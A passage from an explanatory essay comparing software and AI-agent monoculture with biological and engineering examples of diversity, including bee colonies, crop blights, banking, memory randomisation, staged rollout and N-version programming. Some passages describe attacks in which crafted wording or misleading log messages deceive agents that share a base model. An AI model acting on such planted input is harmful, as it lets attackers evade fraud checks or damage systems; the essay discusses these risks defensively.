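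The first arrangement, in which each hospital uses one system but different hospitals use different ones, is also cheaper. Each hospital's staff have only one system to learn and protect, so Schneier's objection to splitting a team between two systems doesn't apply.

### Agents that share a base model

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has applied the same reasoning to AI agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe six ways in which a group of agents controlled by a single organisation can fail even if each agent is safe alone. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same or similar models all fail on the same input. They distinguish this failure, which can occur without any communication between agents, from conformity bias, in which agents talk one another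 into a mistake.

Reid and colleagues regard monoculture as the norm, because making agents different costs money and gives up some of the benefits of standardisation. Buying models from several companies only partly solves the problem, because the models often have similar designs, learn from overlapping web text and go through similar training on human feedback.

Their example is a hypothetical fraud detection system with five agents, all variants of one base model. Each agent has a different job: monitoring transactions, analysing patterns, scoring risks, checking compliance or raising alerts. Fraudsters discover a pattern of wording that the base model always misreads, and every agent lets their transactions through. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence, and the fraud continues until human auditors notice it. Giving the agents different jobs does not help, because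 they all share the base model's flaw. The equivalent in infrastructure would be a log message that the base model misclassifies as harmless. The agents responsible for monitoring the system, diagnosing the fault and reviewing the repair might all overlook it.

Geer and colleagues feared that one attack would disable every machine. Uniformity creates a second risk among agents that check one another's work, because shared errors make those checks misleading. Suppose three agents each judge whether a proposed change is safe, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases, and about one in 730 unanimous verdicts is wrong. If the agents are identical, every verdict is unanimous and one in ten is wrong. An operator who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the agents' errors are independent.

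*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Gradient Institute, recommends treating agreement among models as a possible warning sign, particularly when a case is new or ambiguous. It also recommends checks that don't depend on similar models, such as fixed rules and human reviewers. It acknowledges that variety may reduce consistency and efficiency somewhat, and that the danger of shared errors was still largely theoretical in mid-2025. However, researchers have since found that many models' errors overlap.

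To test for shared blind spots, Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how agents handle familiar kinds of fraud with how they handle new ones. Agents that differ on the familiar cases but all miss the new ones probably share a blind spot. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving every agent the same transactions and calculating how similar the answers are, but this test is less useful. Good agents will also give similar answers when all of them are right, so high similarity is weak evidence of a shared blind spot. The agents may also express the same idea in different words and so look more varied than they are.

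### Bees with one father or ten

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, and Geer and colleagues compared people who use several kinds of computer to farmers who grow more than one crop. Biologists have tested, partly through experiments, whether diversity protects living things.

A queen honeybee mates with a dozen or more males, although one could supply all the sperm she needs. Mating flights take energy and expose her to predators, so biologists have long wondered what she gains. Seeley and Tarpy (2007), in *Queen promiscuity lowers disease within honeybee colonies*, tested whether genetic variety among her workers protects the colony from disease. According to *Queen bee promiscuity boosts hive health* (2006), a Cornell University press release, Tarpy artificially inseminated queens to produce 25 colonies with one father and 24 with ten. Seeley then sprayed the young bees with water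 containing spores of American foulbrood, a highly virulent bacterial disease of bee larvae.

Tarpy and Seeley (2006) reported in *Intracolony genetic diversity significantly affects the incidence of American foulbrood disease* that the colonies with ten fathers had markedly less disease and were stronger by the end of the summer. Workers with the same father share on average 75% of their genes by descent, because drones have only one set of chromosomes. When ten fathers contribute equally, two workers share 30% on average.

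Seeley and Tarpy's experiment is better evidence than a comparison of wild colonies, whose queens might differ in other ways, because the researchers chose how many drones fathered each colony. But they introduced only one disease, and they chose when to do it. Seeley also took part in a study of 20 colonies that caught their diseases naturally. In that study, chalkbrood, a fungal disease, was less common in the genetically varied colonies, as were diseases of young bees overall.

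More variety may help further. Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues (2015), in *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency*, compared queens inseminated by 15, 30 or 60 drones. Colonies with 30 or 60 fathers raised more young per bee than those with 15, and fewer of their samples contained parasitic mites.

But each additional mate can bring in an infection. *The cost of promiscuity* (Roberts, Evison and colleagues, 2015) reports that drones infected with Nosema, a gut parasite, carry its spores in their semen, and that queens inseminated with this semen became infected. An operator that buys software from ten suppliers has a similar problem, because an attacker who compromises any one supplier gains a way into the operator's systems.

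### The maize blight of 1970

The southern corn leaf blight is the standard example of the harm uniformity can do. To make hybrid maize, seed companies must stop one parent plant from pollinating itself, and they used to pay workers to remove its male flowers by hand. In the 1950s they began using a type of maize from Texas that produces no fertile pollen. The plants inherit this trait through their cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, so breeders could add it to many different hybrids. By 1970 about 85% of American maize had this cytoplasm.

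The same trait made the plants highly sensitive to a toxin from a new strain of the blight fungus. In 1970 the strain spread north from the southern states and destroyed about 15% of the national crop, worth roughly a billion dollars. Some southern farms lost more than half of their crop. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that maize with Texas cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to the disease, but the American companies kept using it.

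Farmers were growing many hybrids with different genes in the nucleus, but this variety gave little protection because the fungus exploited something that nearly all of them shared. The fraud example has the same structure. The Texas trait had spread because it saved labour, the same reason Aucsmith gives for why companies standardise their computers.

The blight is weaker evidence about uniformity than the bee experiment, though, because there was no comparable country planted with varied maize, and the wet weather that year also helped the fungus. Most of the crop survived despite its uniformity. The industry still had seed without the trait, so it recovered within about two seasons by returning to ordinary cytoplasm and removing the flowers by hand.

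### Rice in alternating rows

The largest of these experiments took place on farms in Yunnan, in south-western China, where a fungal disease called rice blast was severe. Farmers there mainly grow glutinous rice, which fetches a high price but is very susceptible to blast, and hybrid types, which are fairly resistant. Zhu Youyong and colleagues describe the trials in a chapter of Mew, Borromeo and Hardy's *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (2001).

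In 1998 farmers planted mixtures of rice varieties in all the rice fields of five townships, covering 812 hectares. They kept the hybrid rice at its usual density and added one row of glutinous rice after every four hybrid rows. In 1999 the trial grew to ten townships and 3,342 hectares. At 15 sites in the first year and 30 in the second, the researchers divided a field into three plots, one for the mixture and one for each variety alone. This let them compare how each variety did alone and in the mixture within the same field.

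According to Zhu and colleagues' *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000), the susceptible rice had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more in the mixtures than when grown alone. The resistant rice benefited less, with 1% to 25% less blast in 1998 and an average of 59% less in 1999. The mixed fields produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than the hybrid alone. By the second year the farmers needed no fungicide on the leaves, and in 2000 the method covered 42,500 hectares.

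Part of the extra yield may have had other causes. The farmers added rows without removing any, so each hectare held more plants. ECHOcommunity, an agricultural development network, notes that the taller glutinous plants may also have caught more light. It adds that some other pairs of varieties failed to control blast, and that sorting the two grains was easy only because the farmers harvested by hand.

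An earlier trial, in 1997, failed. The researchers planted each variety in its own plot of about 0.07 hectares, next to plots of other varieties. The area as a whole was diverse, but blast was severe in the susceptible plots. The successful design came from local farmers, who had been putting susceptible rows among resistant ones since about 1983. In alternating rows, most spores from a diseased plant probably land on resistant neighbours, whereas in a single-variety plot they land on other susceptible plants. An operator that puts all its machines of one kind on the same network has an arrangement similar to the 1997 plots.

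The mixture protected the susceptible rice, but the hybrid rice had little blast even when grown alone, so the results support diversity less than they first appear to. A farmer who cared only about avoiding disease could have planted nothing but the hybrid, much as Schneier would choose one well-guarded operating system. Diversity was valuable because people wanted the glutinous rice, and because a uniform resistant crop stays safe only until the fungus overcomes its resistance.

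A mixture can lose its protection too. In another chapter of the same book, S. Koizumi describes Japanese mixtures of rice lines that were nearly identical but carried different resistance genes. Strains of the fungus that could infect some of these lines appeared in the fields. Koizumi concluded that good control needs more lines and a larger share of resistant plants, but the number of suitable genes was limited.

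### Why a varied total can be steadier

Besides disease, changing conditions are a reason to value variety. In 1999 the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed the insurance hypothesis, which holds that species respond differently to conditions such as heat or drought, so when some grow badly, others grow well. Total growth therefore varies less than the growth of individual species, which they called the buffering effect. In their model, average growth was also higher when the species best suited to the current conditions could take over much of the growth.

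The size of the buffering effect depends on how closely the species rise and fall together. Suppose n species have the same average growth and each varies around it by a fraction v. If any two have correlation ρ, the total varies by

v × √([1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n).

With ten species that each vary by 30%, the total varies by only about 9% if they respond independently. If the correlation between each pair of species (ρ) is 0.5, the total varies by 22%, and adding more species can't bring it below 21%. If they all respond identically, the total varies by 30%, the same as a single species. An operator therefore gains little from adding kinds of software that fail under the same conditions.

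Xu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Consistently positive effect of species diversity on ecosystem, but not population, temporal stability*, also found evidence that having more species made the ecosystem steadier without consistently steadying each species. An operator with several kinds of server should likewise expect total capacity to be steadier, but not the capacity of each kind.

When one plant species in a meadow does badly, others grow into the space and light it leaves, but a server can take over another's work only if engineers have built a way to transfer it and left enough spare capacity. If two equal groups of servers each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other can handle only 62.5% of the total load. To survive the loss of either group, both must run at or below 50%. With four equal groups, the limit for surviving the loss of any one is 75%, so using more kinds of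 server reduces the spare capacity an operator has to pay for.

### May's result on complexity

Another well-known result in ecology seems to point the other way. Many ecologists once assumed that more species and more connections make an ecosystem more stable. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May tested this with a mathematical model of random ecosystems. Each of S species would return to its normal numbers if left alone. Any species affects any other with probability C, and the strength of each effect is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. When S is large, the system almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

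σ√(SC) < 1,

and almost certainly does not if this quantity is above 1.

With 100 species and C at 0.1, each species is affected by about ten others, and the system is stable as long as σ is below about 0.32. With 400 species and the same C, σ must be below about 0.16. Larger and more connected random ecosystems therefore tend to be less stable unless their interactions are weaker.

The result refuted the idea that complexity creates stability by itself. It did not show that real ecosystems with many species are unstable, because evolution and extinction have shaped them and their connections are far from random. May also defined stability differently from the insurance hypothesis. His model counts a system as stable only if every species returns to its earlier numbers, whereas the insurance hypothesis concerns the total across species, which can stay steady while individual species rise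 and fall. The model also leaves out diseases and attacks that exploit a shared weakness.

For infrastructure, May's result is mainly a warning about connections. S is the number of interacting parts, whether or not they are alike. A thousand copies of one program that all interact would count as a thousand parts, and replacing half of them with a different program would leave S and C unchanged. Vaccaro's hypothetical case, in which three agents bring down a database by reacting to one another's changes, is closer to what May described. The result would be an argument against diversity where variety adds connected parts, such as programs that translate between systems or agents that supervise other agents.

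### Where software differs from living things

A software company can write a patch and send it to every machine within hours, whereas American farmers had to wait for new seed because a maize plant can't acquire resistance in the middle of the season. Identical machines make patching easier. Advocates of diversity reply that many owners don't install patches promptly. Verizon's median of 43 days for fixing critical flaws suggests that this is still true, more than twenty years after Slammer. AI agents might reduce the delay to hours, which would weaken the reply considerably, although they still couldn't patch a flaw that only the attacker knew about.

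Attackers also choose their targets, whereas a fungus spreads with the wind and weather. They can study a system in private and prepare for several kinds of system at once. Geer and colleagues themselves cited the Nimda worm, which could use any of five separate vulnerabilities. Variety offers little protection against an attacker who has a method for each system.

Defenders of diversity answer that an attacker's choice of target also works in their favour, because attackers prefer common systems. Geer observed in *Monoculture* that Microsoft's near-monopoly of desktop computers attracted nearly all the attacks. Suppose an attack on one kind of system costs $30,000 to develop and earns $100 from each machine it captures. Against a thousand identical machines, it earns $100,000. If the machines are split equally among ten kinds, each attack can earn only $10,000, and a profit-seeking criminal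 will go elsewhere. This protection disappears if AI tools cut the cost of developing an attack to $5,000, since attacking any of the ten kinds then pays. It also doesn't deter a government that wants one particular machine and doesn't care about profit.

Variety also takes more human work in software than in bees. Sexual reproduction mixes genes in every generation without any effort from the beekeeper, although the queen's mating flights are dangerous. People have to write, test and keep patching each additional kind of software. Defenders of diversity reply that this work should be weighed against the harm of losing everything, and that programs can now create some differences between copies automatically. The first reply is convincing for a hospital or payment system, but much less so for a service whose failure would be a minor inconvenience.

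Another difference is that biological populations can tolerate some losses. A colony survives the death of many larvae, and a farmer can accept some diseased plants. Variety in computers gives similar protection against outages when the remaining machines can carry on. But if a thousand machines can all open the same customer database, a thief needs to capture only one. For this kind of attack, Schneier was right that a second system mostly gives the thief another set of flaws to try.

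The case for diversity depends only partly on biology. The calculation for four servers holds for any system in which some failures affect every copy of one kind but no copies of other kinds. Experiments with bees and rice show that variety can greatly reduce the damage from disease in living populations, but they can't establish how often two computer systems will fail independently.

### When everyone diversifies in the same way

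Diversifying each part of a system can make the whole system uniform. In 2011 Nicholas Beale and colleagues, including May, published a mathematical model of banks that divide their money among several assets. Each bank reduces its own risk by spreading its money evenly, but if they all do this, they hold the same investments and tend to fail together.

For example, suppose there are two banks and two independent assets. Each year, each asset has a 9% chance of losing half its value and a 1% chance of losing all of it, and a bank fails if it loses at least half its money.

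| How the banks invest | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each asset | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure by almost three-quarters but nearly triples the chance that both fail. Beale and colleagues assumed that the cost to society grows faster than the number of failed banks. Under that assumption, a regulator would prefer the banks to hold different mixtures, even though an even spread would make each bank individually a little safer.

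According to The Jena Experiment's *New publication from Wang et al in Ecology* (2021), the variety of species within each site and the differences between sites both steady plant growth across a landscape. When sites become more alike, their growth tends to rise and fall together, which makes the landscape less stable.

What happened to the banks could also happen to operators of AI agents. The Kiro team puts unclear questions to models from three providers, which makes sense for one team. If every company consulted the same three, each would be better protected against one provider's mistakes, but an error common to all three models would mislead every company at once. No company has much reason to choose a less suitable model for the sake of the others. The 50% cap would not prevent this, since an industry can comply with it even if every company runs the same mixture of models.

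## The case for uniform design with deliberate variation

The US Air Force's plan to put the same software on all its new desktop computers worried some security experts because it would create a monoculture. In October 2007 the office of the Air Force's chief information officer held a workshop on the question, with 18 speakers from companies and universities. Computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (a different person from Bruce Schneier, who appears in the earlier debates) of Cornell wrote up the findings in Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). They advised the Air Force to adopt the monoculture and then make the copies of the software differ automatically in ways users would not notice.

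### Three classes of attack

Birman and Schneider sorted attacks by who introduced the weakness. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes an administrator or user made when setting up a machine. Technology attacks exploit errors made by the people who designed or wrote the software. Trust attacks exploit a network designer's assumptions about which machines can safely rely on one another.

A monoculture reduces configuration attacks because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and lock it. If staff set up a thousand machines separately, with a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake on each, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one machine is open to attack. At the same error rate, a single approved configuration would have only a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake, but that mistake would be on every machine.

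Standardization makes technology attacks more dangerous, since any flaw in the standard software is present everywhere. Birman and Schneider also expected attackers to adapt. A hostile government has little reason to use a subtle attack while an obvious one works, so fixing configuration mistakes would push it towards exploiting flaws in the software.

The workshop had no data on how common configuration attacks were. Its recommendation depended on the participants' belief that configuration mistakes were an overwhelming source of weakness. The recent figures from Google Cloud and Verizon fit that belief less well, because most intruders now get in by other means, often through software flaws. Attackers may have shifted as Birman and Schneider predicted. Either way, a monoculture now prevents a smaller share of attacks than they assumed, so it needs the added variation more.

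Trust attacks are the class of attack that diversity can make worse. Machines in the same part of a network, which the workshop called an enclave, usually trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who captures one can use it to capture the rest. If an enclave contains ten kinds of machine, each with an independent 5% chance of having a flaw the attacker can use, the attacker has about a 40% chance of finding a way in, compared with 5% if there is only one kind. Birman and Schneider knew of no defence the Air Force could simply add, and recommended redesigning the enclaves so that membership alone gives a machine few rights over its neighbours.

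An AI agent with permission to change every server is an extreme case of such trust. An attacker who can mislead the agent does not need a flaw in any of the servers, because every server will accept the agent's commands.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009), a workshop report, called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense" but acknowledged that nobody could measure diversity well enough to compare one design with another.

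### Randomised memory layout

The artificial diversity Birman and Schneider most wanted was randomising where an operating system's parts sit in memory. Windows Vista, already on sale, could do this, so they urged the Air Force to move to it quickly from Windows XP.

A program's instructions and data have numbered addresses in memory. In one common attack, an intruder sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess replaces the address of the next instruction with the address of code that will give the intruder control. If that code is at the same address on every machine, the attack works on every machine. Randomisation moves the code, so the intruder's address points at something else and the program usually crashes. Angelos Keromytis, one of the workshop's speakers, said such an attack typically lasts two to four instructions.

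Randomisation can produce thousands of variants of one product, and its maker still writes only one patch for all of them. This addresses Bruce Schneier's objection that a company can't buy enough variety to make a difference.

The protection randomisation gives depends on the number of possible layouts. Suppose each of a thousand servers chooses one of 256 layouts at random, and an attacker tries the same address once on each server. On average, the attacker captures about four servers and crashes the rest. With 65,536 layouts, the chance of capturing even one is about 1.5%, but nearly all of them still crash. Randomisation therefore prevents a common-mode takeover by turning it into a common-mode outage. This is useful for a database of customer records, because the thief no longer gets them, but it does little for a service that must stay up. Schneider listed military command among the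 uses that need more than this.

Randomisation also has no effect on attacks that don't depend on memory addresses. For example, a login page that accepts an empty password will do so wherever its code sits in memory. The methods available in 2007 could not handle interpreted code, which another program reads and carries out. They also depended on keeping each layout secret, but the record of memory that a program leaves after a crash might reveal it. The main drawback is in debugging, because crashes from copies with different layouts are harder to compare.

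Agents could accidentally weaken this defence. An agent that restarts every crashed program gives the attacker another guess each time. With 256 layouts and a new one at each restart, an attacker has about an even chance of capturing a given server within 177 attempts, which takes three hours if the agent restarts the program once a minute. The harness should limit restarts and pass repeated crashes to a person. It should also keep memory records out of incident reports that many people can read. None of this protects the agents' own judgement, because a misleading log message reads the same in every memory layout.

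### Releasing changes in stages

Staged rollout makes identical machines differ for a while, and it works best against bad changes that soon cause visible damage. Suppose an operator runs a new version on ten servers for 24 hours, or 240 server-hours. A fault that occurs on each server once every 100 hours on average has about a 91% chance of appearing in the trial. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 hours has only a 2.4% chance, yet it would occur every ten hours on average if a thousand servers ran the new version.

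A fault triggered only by a certain date or unusually heavy traffic can pass every stage of a rollout and then hit the whole fleet at once, as the hidden defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage did. Staging also doesn't protect against flaws already in the old version.

Staged rollout delays updates, which matters most for security patches. If an operator patches 1% of its machines on the first day and reaches 10% on the second, half on the third and all on the fourth, the exposure is the same as leaving the entire fleet unpatched for 2.4 days. Organisations typically take weeks, but even 2.4 days may be too long if attackers are already using the flaw. An operator therefore needs a faster schedule for emergencies, and has to accept a larger risk from the patch itself when using it.

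Engineers designed staged rollout for software releases, but agents also change live systems when they make repairs, and no release process will slow those changes. Limiting each agent separately is not enough, because a thousand agents that may each change one server an hour can change a fleet of a thousand servers in that time. If the agents share a limit of ten servers an hour, a mistake that they all make takes 100 hours to reach the whole fleet, and engineers have a good chance of noticing it on the first ten servers.

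At Google, a shared limit would fit naturally in the control program that handles every agent's requests. AI Operator waits after each repair, which catches repairs that don't work but not those that clear the alert and damage something else. To catch those, the operator would have to watch the other services on the first few machines before letting the agent continue.

Operators also need to release changes to the agents in stages. They could give a new base model or a new instruction to a tenth of the agents first, rather than to every session at once, as Amazon's Kiro system does with corrections. But evidence about agents builds up slowly. Suppose an agent repairs 64% of incidents and a bad update would reduce this to 54%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the operator needs about 375 incidents under each version. A large company might see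 that many in a few days. A small one might wait a year, so it would do better to test the update by replaying old incidents before releasing it.

### Dividing the fleet

An operator can also divide a fleet into isolated parts, often called cells, each with its own servers, database and network. The cells can be identical in design and still limit how far a failure spreads, which provides some of the protection against trust attacks that randomisation lacks. If a thousand servers are split into 20 cells of 50, the four servers captured in the earlier example belong to at most four cells, so the attacker can use misplaced trust to reach at most 200 servers instead of all thousand.

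Cells do not help when the same trigger reaches all of them. If a certain date makes every server fail, all 20 cells fail together. Failures and attacks can also spread between cells through anything they still share, such as a login service or the software that lets one physical computer host many servers. Schneider warned the Air Force about the hosting software in particular, because an attacker who takes it over gains control of every server running on it.

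Dividing a system into cells requires duplicate databases and spare capacity. A cell under heavy load can't use its neighbours' idle servers unless engineers build a connection, and each connection makes the cells less isolated. A customer whose cell fails may also lose all service, even though the other 95% of customers notice nothing.

When agents run the cells, isolation depends mainly on the agents' permissions. A single agent with passwords for all 20 cells removes most of the isolation, even if no network cable connects the cells. An operator could instead give each cell its own agent, authorized to change only that cell. A mistake that the agents share through their base model could still reach all 20 cells. Allowing only one cell to change at a time would cover this case by combining isolation with staging.

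An agent whose permissions cover only one cell may keep repairing a problem that started in another. Letting each agent read data from all 20 cells while changing only its own would help with diagnosis, but a misleading message in one cell's logs could then reach the agents of the other 19.

### Pairs that stop when they disagree

Memory randomisation does not change a program's logic, so every copy has the same logic errors. To address this, some makers of safety equipment have had two teams write different programs for the same task and allowed an action only if both programs agree.

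The Swedish State Railways and the manufacturer LM Ericsson built such a system for the tracks around Gothenburg, where trials began in 1978. Andersson and Hagelin describe it in *Computer Controlled Interlocking System*. About once a second, a computer collects the state of the signals, the track and the points, which are the movable rails that switch a train from one track to another. Two programs written by separate teams process this data, and each produces a command for every device, with extra bits that let the receiver check it. The computer sends one program's command with the other's check bits, and equipment outside the computer compares them before any device acts. If the two programs disagree, signals turn red, according to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

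Suppose each program gives the wrong answer in one of every 1,000 decisions, and a signal turns green only if both programs say so.

| Arrangement | Green when it should be red | Red when it should be green |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two programs, independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Two programs, one error in ten shared | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 530 |

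The pair makes the dangerous error much rarer and the inconvenient one nearly twice as common. A railway can accept this because a red signal delays trains but keeps them apart. The table also shows that the method is still useful when the programs are not fully independent, although shared errors reduce the benefit a hundredfold here.

The two Swedish programs did share one mathematical description of the safety conditions and one set of data about the tracks. Comparing the programs could not reveal an error in the description, so signal and traffic experts examined it closely and tested it in a simulator. If the data left out a set of points, both programs would give the same unsafe green light. Shared faults seem to have been common in such systems. Knight and Leveson cite a report by Taylor that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe had them.

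The Airbus A310 used a similar method for its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. Two programs ran on different microprocessors, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay. The crew could then use backup procedures to fly and land safely. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so disconnecting was safe only for a function the crew could do without.

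A function that must keep running needs a backup that can take over. In the Airbus design that Sommerville (2004) describes in *Airbus fcs*, each flight-control computer has two channels running different software, one to command and one to monitor. When the channels disagree, control passes to another computer. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* likens the channels to two independent computers placed side by side. Airbus (2005) presented the paired channels as protecting safety and the standby computers as protecting availability. Airbus also used two dissimilar types of computer, in case a design error disabled every computer of one type. Keeping the function running therefore requires at least two pairs of channels, and more design work if the pairs are to differ.

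Even this arrangement can have a common-mode failure in the comparison itself. On 14 June 2020 a China Airlines A330 lost all three of its primary flight-control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei, which also disabled its thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew stopped the aircraft with the manual brakes. According to the official findings, reported in AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020*, the two channels in each computer were poorly synchronised and the pilot was moving the rudder pedals, so the channels' rudder commands differed by more than the permitted amount. *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, explains that the channels had read different input values. All three computers used the same comparison rule, so it wrongly shut down all three. A more tolerant limit would have caused fewer false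 alarms but let larger real errors through.

An online service usually shouldn't shut down when its versions disagree. A payment system with two versions would reject about twice as many valid payments as a system with one, and in a hospital, losing access to records might do more harm than the error. Majority voting among three or more versions can keep the service running, but it too depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

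The method suits agents better, because a disagreement can stop the change without stopping the service. If two agents disagree about deleting a database, leaving it alone is nearly always safe. The operator loses some time, and a person can review the case. The exception is an urgent repair, where waiting lets the damage grow. An operator could therefore require agreement for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, and let one agent restart a program or move traffic on its own.

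Agents are also harder to compare than signalling programs. One agent might propose undoing a release and the other adding memory, and both could be right. Requiring them to propose identical repairs would block many good ones. The second agent could instead answer a narrower question, such as whether the first agent's change could destroy data. But if both read the same faulty monitoring data or the same incorrect playbook, they may agree because they share an error, as the Swedish programs would have, so the operator has to check those sources separately.

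### Standards that everyone shares

A shared standard is difficult to vary because its purpose is to let different systems work together, and artificial diversity can't remove a flaw in what the standard requires every program to do. Birman and Schneider called standards a form of monoculture and warned that they could become a larger long-term threat than Windows because they are used across so many products. They still thought it would be foolish for the Air Force to give up standards.

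Public-key cryptography shows both the benefit and the risk of uniform design. It lets computers agree on secret keys over an open network and lets a software maker sign its updates so that others can't forge them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, in tests of its unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in certain algorithms that help to keep the internet secure. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, two teams could each write a perfect program for an affected algorithm, with different memory layouts, and both programs would still be weak.

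The companies named no algorithms and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to newer algorithms. The NSA also listed algorithms to look for. From that list, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many internet connections, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already favoured other choices.

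Everyone who uses an affected algorithm is exposed at the same time, but they can all switch to the same replacement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI say that these standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the affected algorithms' weaknesses. If every company had its own algorithm, no single discovery would threaten them all, but each company would have to find its own flaws and design its own replacement, and few would do this well. Cryptographers trust an algorithm after many people have tried to break it, and they can't give that much attention to thousands of private ones. This attention has also exposed weaknesses in some newer public designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)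 reported in July that its researchers, using an AI model, had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme.

Switching algorithms can be slow even when there is a common replacement. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the NSA urged a move from the older RSA algorithm to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later it told organisations that had not yet moved to save their money and wait for post-quantum algorithms, and the standards for those took another nine years. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that an executive order this year brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. Hurst points out that changing the algorithm on some devices requires replacing the circuit board.

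Operators can add some variation within a standard by using two algorithms together, but this improves security only if an attacker has to break both. In a hybrid key exchange, the computers combine an old algorithm with a new one, and an eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. If each algorithm has an independent 5% chance of failing, the hybrid has a 0.25% chance. Valsorda notes that the NSA now accepts a widely available hybrid, contrary to its previous advice. By contrast, a computer that trusts a signature made with either of two algorithms is exposed if either fails, which has a 9.75% chance under the same assumptions.

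The replacement could become the next monoculture. NIST's main standards for key exchange and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both depend on mathematical objects called structured lattices. On 30 November, a panel of cryptographers assessed a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. An Anthropic model had found the attack, which is unrelated to the weaknesses announced in December. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack needs far too much computing power to threaten the standards at present. The panel expected the attack to improve, and recommended continuing the move to the new standards while using hybrids, making algorithms quick to replace, and standardising more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen one, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

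Agents could make the move faster by listing where each old algorithm is in use and replacing it. Staged rollout is awkward here, however, because adding a new certificate doesn't protect a machine immediately, as an ordinary patch does. Hurst explains that a machine that trusts the new root certificate, which it uses to judge other certificates, remains exposed for as long as it also trusts the old one. An attacker who can forge the old signatures could send a false software update to every cell that accepts them. Agents can add the new certificate in small stages with little risk, but the protection comes only when they remove the old one, and that step will cut off any server they have overlooked that still depends on it.

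## Do separately written programs fail on different inputs?

Spare servers of different kinds and paired signalling programs give the most protection when they fail at different times. The same is true of N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program for the same specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

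In the early 1980s many engineers assumed this independence. Some argued that a company could test two programs by running both on huge numbers of inputs and treating every matching output as correct, without having to work out the right answers. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion that companies might even buy programs by mail order from hobbyists, since voting would make up for the faults. An operator whose AI agents can write three versions of a repair script almost as easily as one might be tempted to make the same assumption.

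### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write part of a simple missile-defence system. The program reads radar reflections and checks them against fifteen conditions, most geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any books but were not allowed to consult each other.

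Nine programs from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got a different set of cases, so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million unusual radar events.

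The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. The number to expect under independence follows from the individual failure rates. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, then

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

is the chance that none fails on a given input, and

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

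is the chance that exactly one does. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed rates, this gives about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The difference was 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
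| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | about 0.001 |

Failures shared by larger groups of programs matter most for voting. Two simultaneous failures are enough to defeat the majority in a system with three versions, but a system with five fails only if three of them do. Three or more of the 27 programs failed together 704 times in the experiment, when fewer than one such case would be expected if the programs failed independently.

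Students working on opposite sides of the country still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them. If the two programs had failed independently at those rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

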